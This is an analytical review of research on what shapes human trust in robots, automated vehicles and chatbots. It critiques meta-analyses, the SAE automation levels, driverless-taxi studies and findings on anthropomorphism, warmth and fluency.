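The two most popular definitions of trust both involve vulnerability, but experimenters rarely study it directly. *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) sorted experiments by what made the participants vulnerable. It included 21 studies from January 2011 to June 2020, with 36 effect sizes that averaged g = 0.36, or 0.33 without four outliers.

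| Source of vulnerability | Average effect on trust (g) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on a robot that may not be competent | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| Giving a robot personal information | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Risking money in a game | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Being close to a large, heavy robot | 0.13 | 0.29 |

McKenna and colleagues found no significant difference between the four groups (p = 0.53). They still conclude that improving robots' performance is the best way to build trust, because only the estimate for performance, 0.49, is significant by itself. The gap between 0.49 and 0.13 is 0.36, with a standard error of √(0.13² + 0.29²) ≈ 0.32. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.26 to 0.98, so there may be no real difference.

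A more basic problem is that none of these numbers measures the effect of being vulnerable. Each study compared two versions of a robot or a situation, and the table shows how much those differences changed trust in each setting. The 0.49 isn't really a measure of the effect of performance either, because the studies behind it include one that compared a robot fitness instructor with a tablet and another that compared a robot's vulnerable remarks with neutral ones. The clearest test of performance compared an algorithm that learned with one that didn't. McKenna and colleagues removed its very large effect (g = 3.03) as an outlier.

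They also removed two of the five effects for large robots. Both were negative (−0.59 and −0.99) and came from one study that varied who or what controlled a home-assistance robot. The simple average of all five is −0.27, while the other three average 0.07, so the direction of the result depends on whether the outliers are included. There is almost no pooled evidence about physical danger, the most obvious difference between robots and chatbots. McKenna and colleagues suggest that experiments on it are rare because they require extra staff and safety precautions.

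### Personality

*A Meta-Analysis of Human Personality and Robot Acceptance in Human-Robot Interaction* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021) pooled 26 studies with 1,611 participants. Its outcome was acceptance, meaning willingness to use a robot for its intended tasks, rather than trust. Trust is one of 13 components of acceptance in its framework, which also include enjoyment, ease of use and actual use.

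The average correlation between personality and acceptance of robots was 0.14, but this varied by trait. Extroversion (0.25), openness (0.24) and agreeableness (0.20) were related to acceptance, while conscientiousness and neuroticism were not. In Yu's meta-analysis, openness had a correlation of only 0.04 with trust in AI. Both results could be right, because a curious person may be keen to try a robot without expecting it to work.

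### Industrial and social robots

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Schaefer and colleagues for the claim that the robot's own features matter most for trust in industry, while human and environmental factors become more important in social care. This is plausible because a welding robot does one job and its mistakes are easy to see, whereas a care robot has to suit the person it looks after, and people differ in what they want.

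The meta-analyses offer little support for this contrast, mainly because they cover different robots. Xu and colleagues excluded industrial robots, so their averages can't show whether a face affects trust in factory robots. *Let's Work Together* (Ötting, Masjutin and colleagues, 2020) did pool studies of robots at work, to examine how interface, controller and appearance affect trust and six other outcomes. In an earlier conference version, Ötting and colleagues warned that the original studies often reported statistics only for significant results, which would make the averages too high.

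Esterwood and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. Personality had a correlation of 0.30 with acceptance when the robot did physical tasks and 0.13 when it did social ones. The user's characteristics mattered more for physical work, which is the reverse of what the contrast predicts. This isn't strong evidence against the contrast, because there were only five studies of physical tasks and ten of social ones, their intervals overlap widely, and the physical tasks included fetching items for someone, which is not much like factory work.

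Differences between questionnaires could also create a false contrast between settings. If researchers in factories use a scale that includes unease at the robot's movements and researchers in care homes don't, movement will seem to matter more in factories.

### Repairing trust after an error

Robots make mistakes, and researchers have tested how they can repair trust afterwards. Esterwood and Robert (2022) list four usual strategies: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. For example, a robot that drops a box could apologize, deny dropping it, explain that the box was wet, or promise not to do it again. Their review found no consistent effects and little theory to predict when a strategy would work, according to *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023).

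Esterwood and Robert's later meta-analysis, which Hindi reports, covers 22 studies with 3,763 participants. Apologies and explanations worked best at repairing trust, but Esterwood calls the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

The meta-analysis included only studies that compared trust repair with no repair, which matters because trust can recover on its own. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), participants' ratings of the reliability and technical competence of a robot designed to bathe people fell after its first errors, then returned almost to their starting level even though the robot kept making mistakes. If the robot had apologised in between, the apology would have appeared effective without a no-repair group for comparison.

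A robot's words can repair trust only to a limited extent. *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes* (Wadley, 2023) reports an experiment in which none of the four repair strategies fully restored trust after three mistakes. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, an apology improved how people felt about communicating with the robot more than it restored their belief in its competence. Optimistic participants dismissed a single error whether or not the robot apologized, while pessimistic participants wanted to see the robot correct it.

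The reason given for a robot's failure also affects how trust recovers. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining that harm resulted from an error restored people's belief in the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity, while explaining that it resulted from a choice restored only their belief in its ability. In the online experiment reported in *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025), compensation worked better than the other strategies.

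The evidence on denial is mixed. It was one of three repair strategies that worked in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, but in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) it caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. Both findings could hold, since people may believe a denial and still find it unpleasant.

The small effect of trust repair may not be a bad thing. An apology doesn't make a robot less likely to drop the next part, so a worker whose trust recovers after one is worse calibrated than before. An explanation can do better if it is simple and helps the worker predict the next failure. For example, a worker who learns that the gripper slips on wet metal can watch the robot only when it handles wet parts. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* lists complex explanations among the design problems that frustrate users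 and hinder trust.

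## What shapes trust in automated vehicles, and what does the level of automation do?

People trust an automated vehicle less after it fails and more after an uneventful ride, while human-like features make little difference on average. The effect of the level of automation is less clear. A higher level gives people less control, and it also changes how much harm a failure can do and how easily they can notice one. Reviews of automated vehicles do not separate these changes.

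### The SAE levels

The usual scale for driving automation comes from the engineering body SAE, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels by the roles of the person and the system. The table's examples come from *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023), a paper on how researchers define and measure trust in driving automation.

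| Level | SAE's name | Example | The person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Lane-departure warning | Drives |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead | Drives and supervises the feature |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Adaptive cruise control and lane centring together | Drives and supervises both features |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | A system that drives in traffic jams | May stop watching the road, but must take over on request |
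| 4 | High Driving Automation | A driverless taxi that works only in certain areas | Passenger |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | A driverless taxi that works wherever a human could drive | Passenger |

A level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 in town, once the driver switches the features off. The levels also describe people's roles, which may differ from what they do. Someone who turns on adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road is still the driver under SAE's definition.

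Researchers don't always follow SAE's names for the levels of automation. *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, for example, calls Level 4 "fully automated driving", although SAE uses "full" for Level 5. So when a review compares "full" with "partial" automation, its groups may not match SAE's levels.

### Why Level 3 is different

At Level 3, a person may read or watch a film while the car drives, but must take over when the car signals them to, perhaps because of roadworks ahead. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, which reproduces SAE's table of roles, adds that the person must be receptive to relevant failures in the vehicle.

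The user therefore has to trust the car both to drive well and to recognise in time when it can't. Experience is a much better guide to the first than to the second. Suppose a car needs help on one trip in 50 and fails to ask for it on one in ten of those trips. A commuter who makes 100 trips will see the car drive for many hours but will need to take over only about twice, and both times the car will probably ask. The commuter could easily conclude that the car always asks, although over 500 trips it will fail to ask about once.

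A Level 5 passenger never has to take over, so the main decision is whether to get in. Walker and colleagues argue that overtrust is the main danger at lower levels, because drivers may stop supervising the car. At higher levels, they see the main risk as people avoiding a car that would have served them well, which they consider less serious. That is reasonable if Level 4 and 5 cars are as capable as their designers intend, but the SAE level describes a car's design and doesn't certify that it drives safely. A passenger can overtrust a driverless taxi that drives badly, and cannot correct its mistakes.

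The line between Levels 3 and 4 is also less sharp than the table suggests. According to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, the 2021 revision of the SAE standard allows for some automated fallback at Level 3 and some alerts to people in the vehicle at Level 4. A Level 3 car that can stop safely by itself would be less dangerous if its user fell asleep.

*Trust in Level 3 Automated Vehicles* (2025) is a systematic review specifically of Level 3, which it treats as a transitional stage. It is a three-page conference paper, so it has little room for the details of individual studies. Researchers no longer have to rely on hypothetical cars, because Level 3 systems are already on sale. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence covers these systems in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

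### Control, harm and the chance to correct

Moving from a low level to a high one can change three things that affect trust.

- **Control:** the person decides less about how the car drives.
- **Harm:** the car's mistakes may do more damage, because no driver is ready to catch them.
- **Observation and correction:** the person has less chance to notice a mistake and put it right.

These do not always change together. A failure in a Level 3 system that drives only in slow traffic jams could do less harm than a failure in a Level 2 system on a motorway. A Level 3 user absorbed in a film may miss a mistake they could have corrected, while a robotaxi passenger can't correct a mistake even if they see it.

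The evidence that control matters is fairly consistent. Chen, Slade and colleagues (2025), in *User acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, combined a meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20 interviews and identified loss of personal control and loss of autonomy as critical influences on adoption. *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025) takes its title from a participant's complaint. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, three in four Americans wanted to be able to take control if something went wrong. People who had ridden in a self-driving car wanted this as much as everyone else, even though they were about three times as likely to think AI-powered transport more reliable. The wish for control therefore reflects more than doubt about how well the car drives. People may simply want an emergency option, so this wish isn't evidence that they trust a car less without a steering wheel.

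The three changes could cancel each other out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing control lowers trust by 0.4 points, the greater potential harm lowers it by 0.2, and no longer watching the road raises it by 0.6 because passengers miss the car's small mistakes. An experiment comparing Level 2 with Level 4 would then find no difference in trust, although all three changes affected it.

A better experiment would keep the car's driving and its mistakes the same, and vary the three conditions independently. Some participants would have a working brake pedal and others wouldn't, some would travel at 20 km/h and others at 100, and some would watch the road while others watched a film. That makes eight combinations, so it would need many participants, but it could show which change affects trust.

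### What the reviews find about level

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) compared full with partial automation in *What drives people to use automated vehicles?*, which studies acceptance rather than trust itself. They added trust and perceived risk to the Technology Acceptance Model, in which people accept a technology if they find it useful and easy to use.

They fitted this model to data from 36 studies using meta-analytic structural equation modelling. The method pools the correlations between each pair of variables, then estimates how strongly each variable predicts acceptance with the others held constant. If people who trust a car also tend to find it useful, for instance, the model is meant to separate the contribution of trust from that of usefulness.

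Trust contributed most to acceptance, followed by perceived usefulness, perceived risk and ease of use. Trust ranked first for both full and partial automation. Perceived risk was significant only for full automation, and ease of use only for partial automation. This makes sense because the passenger in a fully automated car has little to operate and can't step in to prevent a crash.

But the level of automation may not explain this pattern. Zhang and colleagues also found that risk was significant and ease of use was not in American samples and in middle-aged samples. If many of the studies of full automation surveyed middle-aged Americans, the three results could be a single result, and country or age could be its cause.

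The comparison also shows how strongly trust predicts acceptance at each level, not whether people trust one level more than another. *Users' acceptance of private automated vehicles* (Kaye, Somoray and colleagues) pooled Levels 3 to 5, so its averages combine cars that need a person to take over with cars that don't.

Much of this research describes one level of automation to respondents instead of comparing levels. Kaye and colleagues define acceptance as attitudes towards using automated vehicles in the future, or the intention or willingness to do so, and call for studies of people who have experienced the vehicles. Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, modelled acceptance of Level 3 among more than 9,000 car drivers in nine countries, most of whom presumably knew such cars only from a description. A survey about one level can't show how the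 level of automation affects people's responses. Researchers could learn more by randomly assigning respondents to descriptions of different levels, although they would still be measuring reactions to a description.

### Causes and effects of trust

Reviews of acceptance mostly cover the effects of trust rather than its causes. Kaye and colleagues started with 2,354 articles and kept 35, most of which used self-reported measures. Trust and sensation seeking each had a significant positive correlation with the intention to use an automated vehicle. Age was not significantly related to acceptance, and people who knew more about automated vehicles were less inclined to use them.

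A correlation between trust and intention doesn't show which came first. In Zhang and colleagues' model, trust leads to acceptance, but the researchers chose that direction. People who like the idea of sleeping on the way to work may decide that they want an automated car and then persuade themselves that it is safe. Zhang and colleagues suggest that building trust could be the most useful way to increase acceptance, but correlations can't show that.

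Trust can affect how people behave in a car as well as whether they want one. *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust* (2025), a study of 34 people, linked higher trust with more attention to the displays inside the vehicle, especially during automated driving and handovers. Trust could therefore reinforce itself, since people who trust the car watch the road less and so see fewer of the mistakes that would lower their trust. However, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2023) found that drivers' initial trust made no difference to how well they took over from the automation.

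*Meta-Trend of Trust Factors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Vongvit, Lee and colleagues, 2022) has the longest list of causes of trust, with fifty factors found in the literature. It ranked them by how often they appeared there, not by effect size, using Pareto analysis, which picks out the few items that make up most of a total. *Trust evaluation of automated vehicles* (Hu, Xing and colleagues) grouped factors by driver, vehicle and driving environment, and found that their influence varied considerably.

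A car's failure is a clear cause of lower trust. *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022) compared reactions to a vehicle that failed with reactions to one that didn't. Trust in the specific situation was lower after failure, with F(1,104) = 19.7. For two groups, this converts to a correlation:

r = √(F / (F + 104)) = √(19.7 / 123.7) ≈ 0.40

Yu's average for performance in experiments with AI was only 0.15, but a vehicle failing is a much bigger difference in performance than a slight loss of accuracy. Failure had no significant effect on people's general tendency to trust or on the trust they already had. This is reassuring, because a difference would have suggested that the two groups were unlike each other from the start.

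### Human-like cars

Human-like features affect trust much less in automated vehicles than in AI in general. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?*, a meta-analysis of 70 effect sizes from 66 articles with 5,903 participants, found a non-significant average effect of d = 0.04. That is an r of about 0.02, compared with Yu's average of 0.32 for anthropomorphism in AI.

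The average combines a positive effect of auditory features, such as a human voice (0.30), with a negative effect of visual features (−0.48). These convert to correlations of about 0.15 and −0.23. Xu and colleagues found a similar correlation for voices in robots and other agents (0.13), but they found a small positive effect of appearance.

One possible explanation is that passengers can hear from a voice that the car is about to brake while they look at the road, whereas a face on the dashboard gives them something else to look at. If so, people would be responding to the information and not to how human the voice sounds. An experiment could test this by giving the same messages in a human voice and an obviously synthetic one.

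Making an in-car agent more human-like doesn't always increase trust. *Too Much Is as Bad as Too Little* tested an agent that called drivers by name, expressed emotions, did both or did neither. Drivers' behaviour showed less trust when the agent did both than when it only expressed emotions. The study had 84 participants across four conditions, so this result is suggestive at best. *In-Vehicle Virtual Agents* (2025), a systematic review, found that researchers differ in how they define, build and assess human-like agents, so an average across their studies may combine quite different agents and measures.

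### How drivers calibrate their trust

Walker and colleagues' framework describes how a driver's trust develops:

1. Before using the car, a person forms a mental model of how it behaves, based on their personality, the media and what other people have told them.
2. This model produces expectations, which the paper calls initial learned trust.
3. On the first drive, those expectations influence whether the person relies on the car in a particular situation, such as a sharp bend.
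4. The person sees how the car behaves and judges whether relying on it was appropriate.
5. They update their mental model, and with it their trust. The paper calls this updated trust dynamic learned trust, and it guides their next decision to rely on the car.

They illustrate this with a study by Beggiato and colleagues, in which 15 people who had never used adaptive cruise control read the manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. Limitations they had read about but not encountered tended to drop out of their mental models.

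This example also shows why stable trust may not be calibrated. The drivers' trust became stable on their usual route while they were forgetting some of the things the system couldn't do. An unfamiliar road could have exposed one of those limits.

Walker and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure experience by the number of different situations a driver has met, not by hours or kilometres. A driver can cover a thousand kilometres of straight motorway and learn little about roundabouts. The principle is good but hard to apply because, as they acknowledge, nobody agrees on what counts as one situation. For example, a bend in the rain could count as a new situation or as the same one as that bend in dry weather.

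Walker and colleagues also include recovery from errors in the process. A driver who has successfully taken over after a sensor failure learns both that the car can fail and that they can cope. The researchers expect this sense of control to improve calibration, but they don't test this in the paper. Passengers at Level 4 or 5 can't learn this way because they have nothing to take over.

The paper criticises trust measures for lacking objectivity, reliability and validity. Some reduce trust to a yes or no, and others measure something else, such as acceptance. It recommends that researchers specify the system and situation they are asking about, keep the original wording of questionnaires, measure trust repeatedly and combine ratings with behaviour. It cites a study by Hergeth and colleagues in which drivers' reported trust was strongly related to how often they checked on the automation.

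These are sensible recommendations, but the paper is less convincing on calibration. It argues that assessing the balance between trust and the car's capabilities offers more insight than objective measurement. That is hard to reconcile with its complaint about a lack of objectivity. Mehrotra and colleagues' review of appropriate trust shows that "calibrated" can have many meanings when no measure is stated.

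### Simulators and imagined cars

According to Walker and colleagues, most studies of trust in automated vehicles use driving simulators and last an average of two hours per participant. Many others are surveys about vehicles that respondents have never used. *Trust, risk perception, and intention to use autonomous vehicles*, a bibliometric review, lists an international questionnaire of 5,000 people and a paper on preparing national policy among the field's most cited works.

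Simulators can reproduce a loss of control and a driver who isn't watching the road, but they can't put participants in physical danger. They may therefore miss much of the effect of potential harm on trust.

Results from real vehicles don't always match those from surveys. *Human factors, user requirements and user acceptance of ride-sharing in automated vehicles* reports some contradictions between the two on how willing people are to accept and use shared Level 4 vehicles. It suggests this may be partly because the online respondents had never interacted with one.

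### Real driverless rides

Researchers can now use driverless taxis to study trust on real roads. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of Users’ Trust in and Willingness to Pay*, took 30 people on their first ride in a commercial driverless taxi, along about 15 km of urban roads in Guangzhou, China. Average trust rose by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval of 0.34 to 1.13.

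Part of the rise may come from a change in the questionnaire's wording. For four of the six statements, people rated what they expected before the ride (for example, "I would feel safe in the autonomous vehicle") and what they had experienced after it ("I felt safe in the autonomous vehicle"). Someone could feel safe on one quiet trip and still doubt the next. Two experimenters also sat in the car, which may have reassured people, and nobody took an ordinary taxi ride for comparison.

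In *Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users’ Trust and Riding Comfort*, Xie, Wang and He (2025) gave 16 people two rides each, at least three days apart. Trust rose by 0.55 points during the first ride. Before the second ride it was 0.38 points above its starting level, so about a third of the gain had faded. After the second ride it was 0.59 points above the starting level, barely higher than after the first. The 0.38 is probably the best estimate of a lasting change, because it compares trust before each ride rather than right after one.

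The study also tested whether a screen showing the car's planned path would increase trust, as earlier studies in simulators and staged conditions had suggested. The screen had little effect. But participants had to watch a documentary during both rides, their payment depended on answering questions about it, and an experimenter reminded them to concentrate if they looked elsewhere. They may not have paid much attention to the screen, so the earlier findings could still be right.

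Surveys from 2026 show much larger differences between riders and non-riders. In a Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 40% of past riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in a driverless car, compared with 5% of people who had never ridden in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala found that 72% of riders and 21% of non-riders would be at least somewhat comfortable riding alone.

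Those gaps of 35 and 51 percentage points are about the same size if comfort follows a bell curve with the same spread among riders and non-riders. In the Pew survey, the threshold for being very comfortable would be 0.25 standard deviations above the riders' average and 1.64 above the non-riders', so the two averages would differ by 1.39. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, the lower threshold would be 0.58 below the riders' average and 0.81 above the non-riders', which is also a difference of 1.39.

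A first ride probably explains only part of this gap. If trust scores in the Guangzhou studies had a standard deviation of about one point, the rise of 0.38 to 0.74 points would be a quarter to a half of the gap. The comparison is rough, because the studies asked different questions in different countries. Much of the rest is probably self-selection, since people who already feel comfortable are more likely to book a ride. American riders also tend to be younger, with adults aged 25 to 44 more than ten times as likely to have ridden as those aged 65 or over.

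Real rides therefore support the idea that experience raises trust, but they are much weaker evidence about calibration, meaning whether passengers' trust matches the car's performance. Wang and colleagues report that all 30 of their rides went smoothly. *Users’ Trust Evolvement in Fully Driverless Robotaxis During First Ride* (2026) follows how trust changes during a ride and in different traffic scenarios, which comparing trust before and after the ride can't show. To test calibration, researchers would also need rides in which the car hesitates, brakes for no reason or gets stuck, and would have to check whether trust falls by an appropriate amount.

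## What shapes trust in chatbots?

Reviews generally find that people trust a chatbot more when it seems competent and when it seems human, but the evidence on seeming human is weaker and less consistent. A chatbot's errors can be harder to notice than a self-driving car's because a wrong answer can read exactly like a right one, so people judge a chatbot partly by how it communicates.

Researchers study trust in chatbots more than trust in any other kind of AI system. The review of more than 500 studies lists 112 entries for AI chatbots and 63 for ChatGPT, compared with 35 for robots and 18 for autonomous vehicles. Its conversational AI category totals 282 entries, but 78 of those are about AI in general. Aksoy and Bush (2024) analysed 955 studies on trust in conversational agents from 2009 to 2024.

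### Five groups of predictors

Ng and Zhang sort the predictors of trust in their 40 articles into five groups. Other studies and reviews supply an example of each.

- **User:** Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, and the others at 2.85.
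- **Machine:** Bach and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted an animated interviewer more when its voice was lower.
- **Interaction:** In the same study, the interviewer asked 16 questions like those at airport security, in four blocks, and trust rose after every block.
- **Social:** Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of Key Influencing Factors and Their Effects on User Trust*, found an average correlation of 0.45 between trust in AI assistants and social influence. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who studied automated vehicles.)
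- **Context:** They also found that performance had a stronger relation with trust in practical uses, such as banking, than in leisure.

The animated interviewer is unusual because it asked questions and gave no answers, so the accuracy of its information can't explain why trust rose over the four blocks.

Other reviews of chatbots group the causes of trust differently. *Factors of Trust Building in Conversational AI Systems* (2024) divides them into system, environment and user factors. An earlier review, *User Trust in AI Chatbot*, divides them into humanoid factors, service quality and content, which leaves no obvious place for the user's characteristics.

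Ng and Zhang also sort the outcomes of trust into five domains: affective, relational, behavioural, cognitive and psychological. But researchers mostly study what people intend to do. Across all kinds of AI, the 500-study review lists 144 entries for intention to use a system, 13 for actual use and eight for following a recommendation.

Ng and Zhang call for longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. The Edinburgh survey shows why they are needed. The gap in trust between frequent and infrequent ChatGPT users is d = 0.67, or r = 0.30 after allowing for the unequal groups. Using ChatGPT may have built the students' trust, or those who distrusted it may have stopped using it, and a single survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

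### Scripted bots and language models

Reviews of chatbots often combine studies of two different technologies. A scripted bot matches the user's message to a topic and returns an answer written in advance. When it fails, the user can usually tell, because it asks them to rephrase or answers some other question. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, composes a new answer to almost any question, and a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Findings about how people react to a bot's failures may therefore not carry over from scripted bots to language models.

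All six studies of virtual agents in Bach and colleagues' review predate ChatGPT. In these studies, users placed more trust in agents with human-like features, especially benevolent ones such as smiling or showing interest in the user. Users also placed more trust in agents that seemed physically or psychologically close, and in agents that consistently completed their tasks satisfactorily. Bach and colleagues call this last quality "integrity", but it is closer to what Mayer and colleagues call ability.

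The review also reports that people trusted text more than a synthetic voice. This finding comes from a study of human–robot interaction in which participants responded to short written or spoken scenarios, so it is weak evidence about whether a chatbot should use voice. Synthetic voices have also improved greatly since 2021.

Human-like cues may matter less for language models than for scripted bots. Giving a scripted bot a name and some small talk made it seem noticeably more human, but a language model already replies to what the user said in ordinary conversational language, so adding a name changes less.

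Few reviews cover language models alone. *Trust in Students’ Voluntary Use of ChatGPT and Generative AI* found only 11 studies from 2023 to 2025, which defined and measured trust in substantially different ways. *Unveiling the Drivers of ChatGPT Adoption* pools 30 studies, but its outcome is adoption, not trust. The larger meta-analyses combine studies of old and new chatbots.

### What the pooled results show

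Zhang and colleagues searched for studies of AI assistants published from 2015 to July 2024. They included 65 articles with 106 effect sizes and 44,803 participants.

| Antecedent | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Social influence | 0.45 |
| Social presence | 0.44 |
| Performance | 0.43 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.42 |
| Perceived ease of use | 0.32 |
| Anthropomorphism | 0.28 |
| Perceived risk | −0.34 |

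The figure for performance is well above Yu's average of 0.24 for AI in general. Differences in method may explain part of the gap, since many of the studies analyse survey answers, and Yu's average for performance was also higher in correlational studies (0.36).

Anthropomorphism has the weakest relation with trust in the table, but the way Zhang and colleagues converted their data may have contributed to this. When a study didn't report a correlation, they estimated one from its regression coefficient, β, which describes how strongly a factor predicts trust with the other factors held constant. For positive coefficients, the formula is

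r = 0.98 × β + 0.05

If a study's model includes both anthropomorphism and social presence, the β for anthropomorphism leaves out any effect that works through social presence. The formula for converting β to a correlation can't restore that effect. It also turns a β of zero into a correlation of 0.05, so a study that found no effect counts as a small positive result.

The correlations behind these averages differ greatly between practical and leisure uses. In practical settings, trust had a correlation of 0.58 with performance and 0.16 with anthropomorphism. In leisure settings, the correlations were 0.29 and 0.35, respectively. Based on the squared correlations, performance accounts for about 34% of the variation in trust in practical settings and 8% in leisure settings, while anthropomorphism accounts for about 3% and 12%.

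This pattern is plausible because someone asking about a bank transfer mainly needs the right answer. But the division into practical and leisure uses is rough. Zhang and colleagues class healthcare, finance and hospitality as practical, and retail and household assistants as leisure. One of their examples of a leisure use is asking a household assistant for the weather, which is a practical question with a right answer.

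Gupta and Chauhan (2026), in *Bridging the trust gap*, pooled 40 publications on chatbots from before the end of 2024 and proposed two routes to trust. On the cognitive route, people trust a chatbot because it is useful, easy to use and gives good service. On the affective route, they trust it more because features such as empathetic replies make it seem human. The review found support for both routes. It placed the chatbot's intelligence on the affective route, but intelligence seems to fit the cognitive route better, because a user who trusts a chatbot for seeming intelligent is judging its competence.

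The two meta-analyses agree that anthropomorphism is more strongly related to trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones. For usefulness, Zhang and colleagues also found a much stronger relation in Eastern cultures (0.69 against 0.23), but Gupta and Chauhan found a stronger one in Western cultures. Both reviewed chatbot research from roughly the same years, so the disagreement probably comes from which studies each team included and how it classified them. Neither meta-analysis is a good basis for designing a chatbot for a particular country.

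### Social presence

A chatbot has no body, but it takes turns in a conversation and responds to what the user has just written. This can create social presence, as a robot's voice or gestures can. If human-like features raised trust only through presence, the correlation between anthropomorphism and presence would have to be

0.28 / 0.44 ≈ 0.64

Two ratings as similar as "it seems human" and "it feels like someone is there" could easily be that closely related. The same calculation for robots required a value of 0.8, which is implausible, so presence may explain more of the effect in chatbots than in robots. Both estimates are rough.

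Human-like features may also matter more for trust in agents without a physical body. Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, in *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust*, pooled 62 studies with 18,878 participants and found stronger effects in such agents than in physical robots. Xu and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since social cues had more effect when the robot was in the room.

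In healthcare, the rapid review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* reports a consensus among four articles that human-like traits improve patients' trust. The articles cover surgical robots and robot doctors as well as chatbots, and two of them attribute the effect to social presence.

The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes several experiments in which human-like qualities had no effect on trust, or affected it only under certain conditions. In one, describing an AI as human-like affected whether people took its advice only when the analysis controlled for how competent they thought the AI was. By contrast, a survey of people who already used voice assistants found that those who saw their assistant as more human-like also trusted its integrity more. The survey can't show that human-likeness caused the trust, since people who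 have relied on an assistant for years may start to see it as more human-like.

Bouyzourn and Birch also found that human-likeness didn't predict students' trust in ChatGPT. The strongest predictors were how expert the students thought it was and how ethically they thought it operated. But the students all rated the same product, so if they thought it was about equally human, the survey could not have detected even a large effect of human-likeness.

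### Warmth

Warmth, the sense that a chatbot means well, can increase trust, and some of the evidence comes from experiments on the chatbot's wording. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* cites research on medical chatbots in which empathic wording made the chatbot seem warmer, which led to more trust and a stronger intention to use it. The benefit depended on the empathy seeming authentic.

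That condition may be hard to meet once people know they are talking to a machine. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 492 people take part in a text version of a procedure that helps strangers become close quickly, with replies from either a person or a language model. The model's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when the researchers told participants that a human had written them. The model's words were evidently warm enough, but knowing their source reduced the effect. Closeness isn't the same as trust, though, since a user could believe a chatbot's medical information and still feel distant from it.

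Warmth also seems to build more trust in some chatbots than in others. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes a study in which warmth created more trust than competence did in human-like chatbots, while the reverse was true of machine-like ones. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* similarly reports earlier research in which chatbots in the role of a friend gained affective trust quickly, while those in the role of a servant gained trust more slowly, by doing their tasks well.

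Warmth carries the most risk in mental-health chatbots. *Trust in LLM-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health Support* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of generative AI and found that functional assistants mainly involved cognitive trust, while therapeutic companions also involved a broader affective trust, like the bond between a patient and a therapist.

This contrast may come partly from how trust was measured. Most studies in the review measured it through feelings such as comfort, perceived empathy and psychological safety, and researchers who study companion chatbots are especially likely to ask about feelings. The review is more persuasive on the dangers. It links trust to emotional relief and engagement, but also to excessive reliance and to inadequate responses when users disclosed a crisis. A chatbot that replies kindly to someone after a bad day may still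 respond badly to someone who mentions suicide, and users can't tell this from the kind replies.

### Fluent answers

People may also take a chatbot's fluency as a sign of knowledge. Fluency is a less reliable sign in language models than in people. Someone who can explain a tax rule clearly has usually learned it, but a language model can write equally clearly about a rule that doesn't exist.

*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) argues that trust in chatbots rests on mental shortcuts and social cues like these. It concludes that this trust is often higher, quicker to form and less well calibrated than trust in industrial automation. That is plausible, but the paper supports it by argument and doesn't compare chatbot users' trust with factory operators' trust.

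There is little direct evidence on how fluency affects trust. The Edinburgh students' trust depended heavily on how expert ChatGPT seemed, which is consistent with fluency increasing trust, but they could have judged its expertise by its results. One student told interviewers that its writing "sounds great if you skim it" but doesn't say much. Her trust had fallen as she noticed it repeating the same sentence structures, so fluency may impress people less over time.

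Students who said they understood how language models work also trusted ChatGPT less than other students did (3.06 against 3.35). Perhaps they knew that a model can easily produce fluent text. But the difference is only just significant (p = 0.049), and students who said only that they were familiar with language models trusted ChatGPT as much as the rest.

Researchers could isolate the effect of fluency by giving people answers that state the same facts in either polished or clumsy prose. If people trusted the polished answers more, accuracy could not explain the difference.

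### Personal data

Users who worry about what will happen to their data trust a chatbot less, and those who trust it disclose more to it. The 500-study review lists privacy risk among the antecedents of trust and disclosure among the consequences. A survey that finds a link between trust and disclosure can't show which came first.

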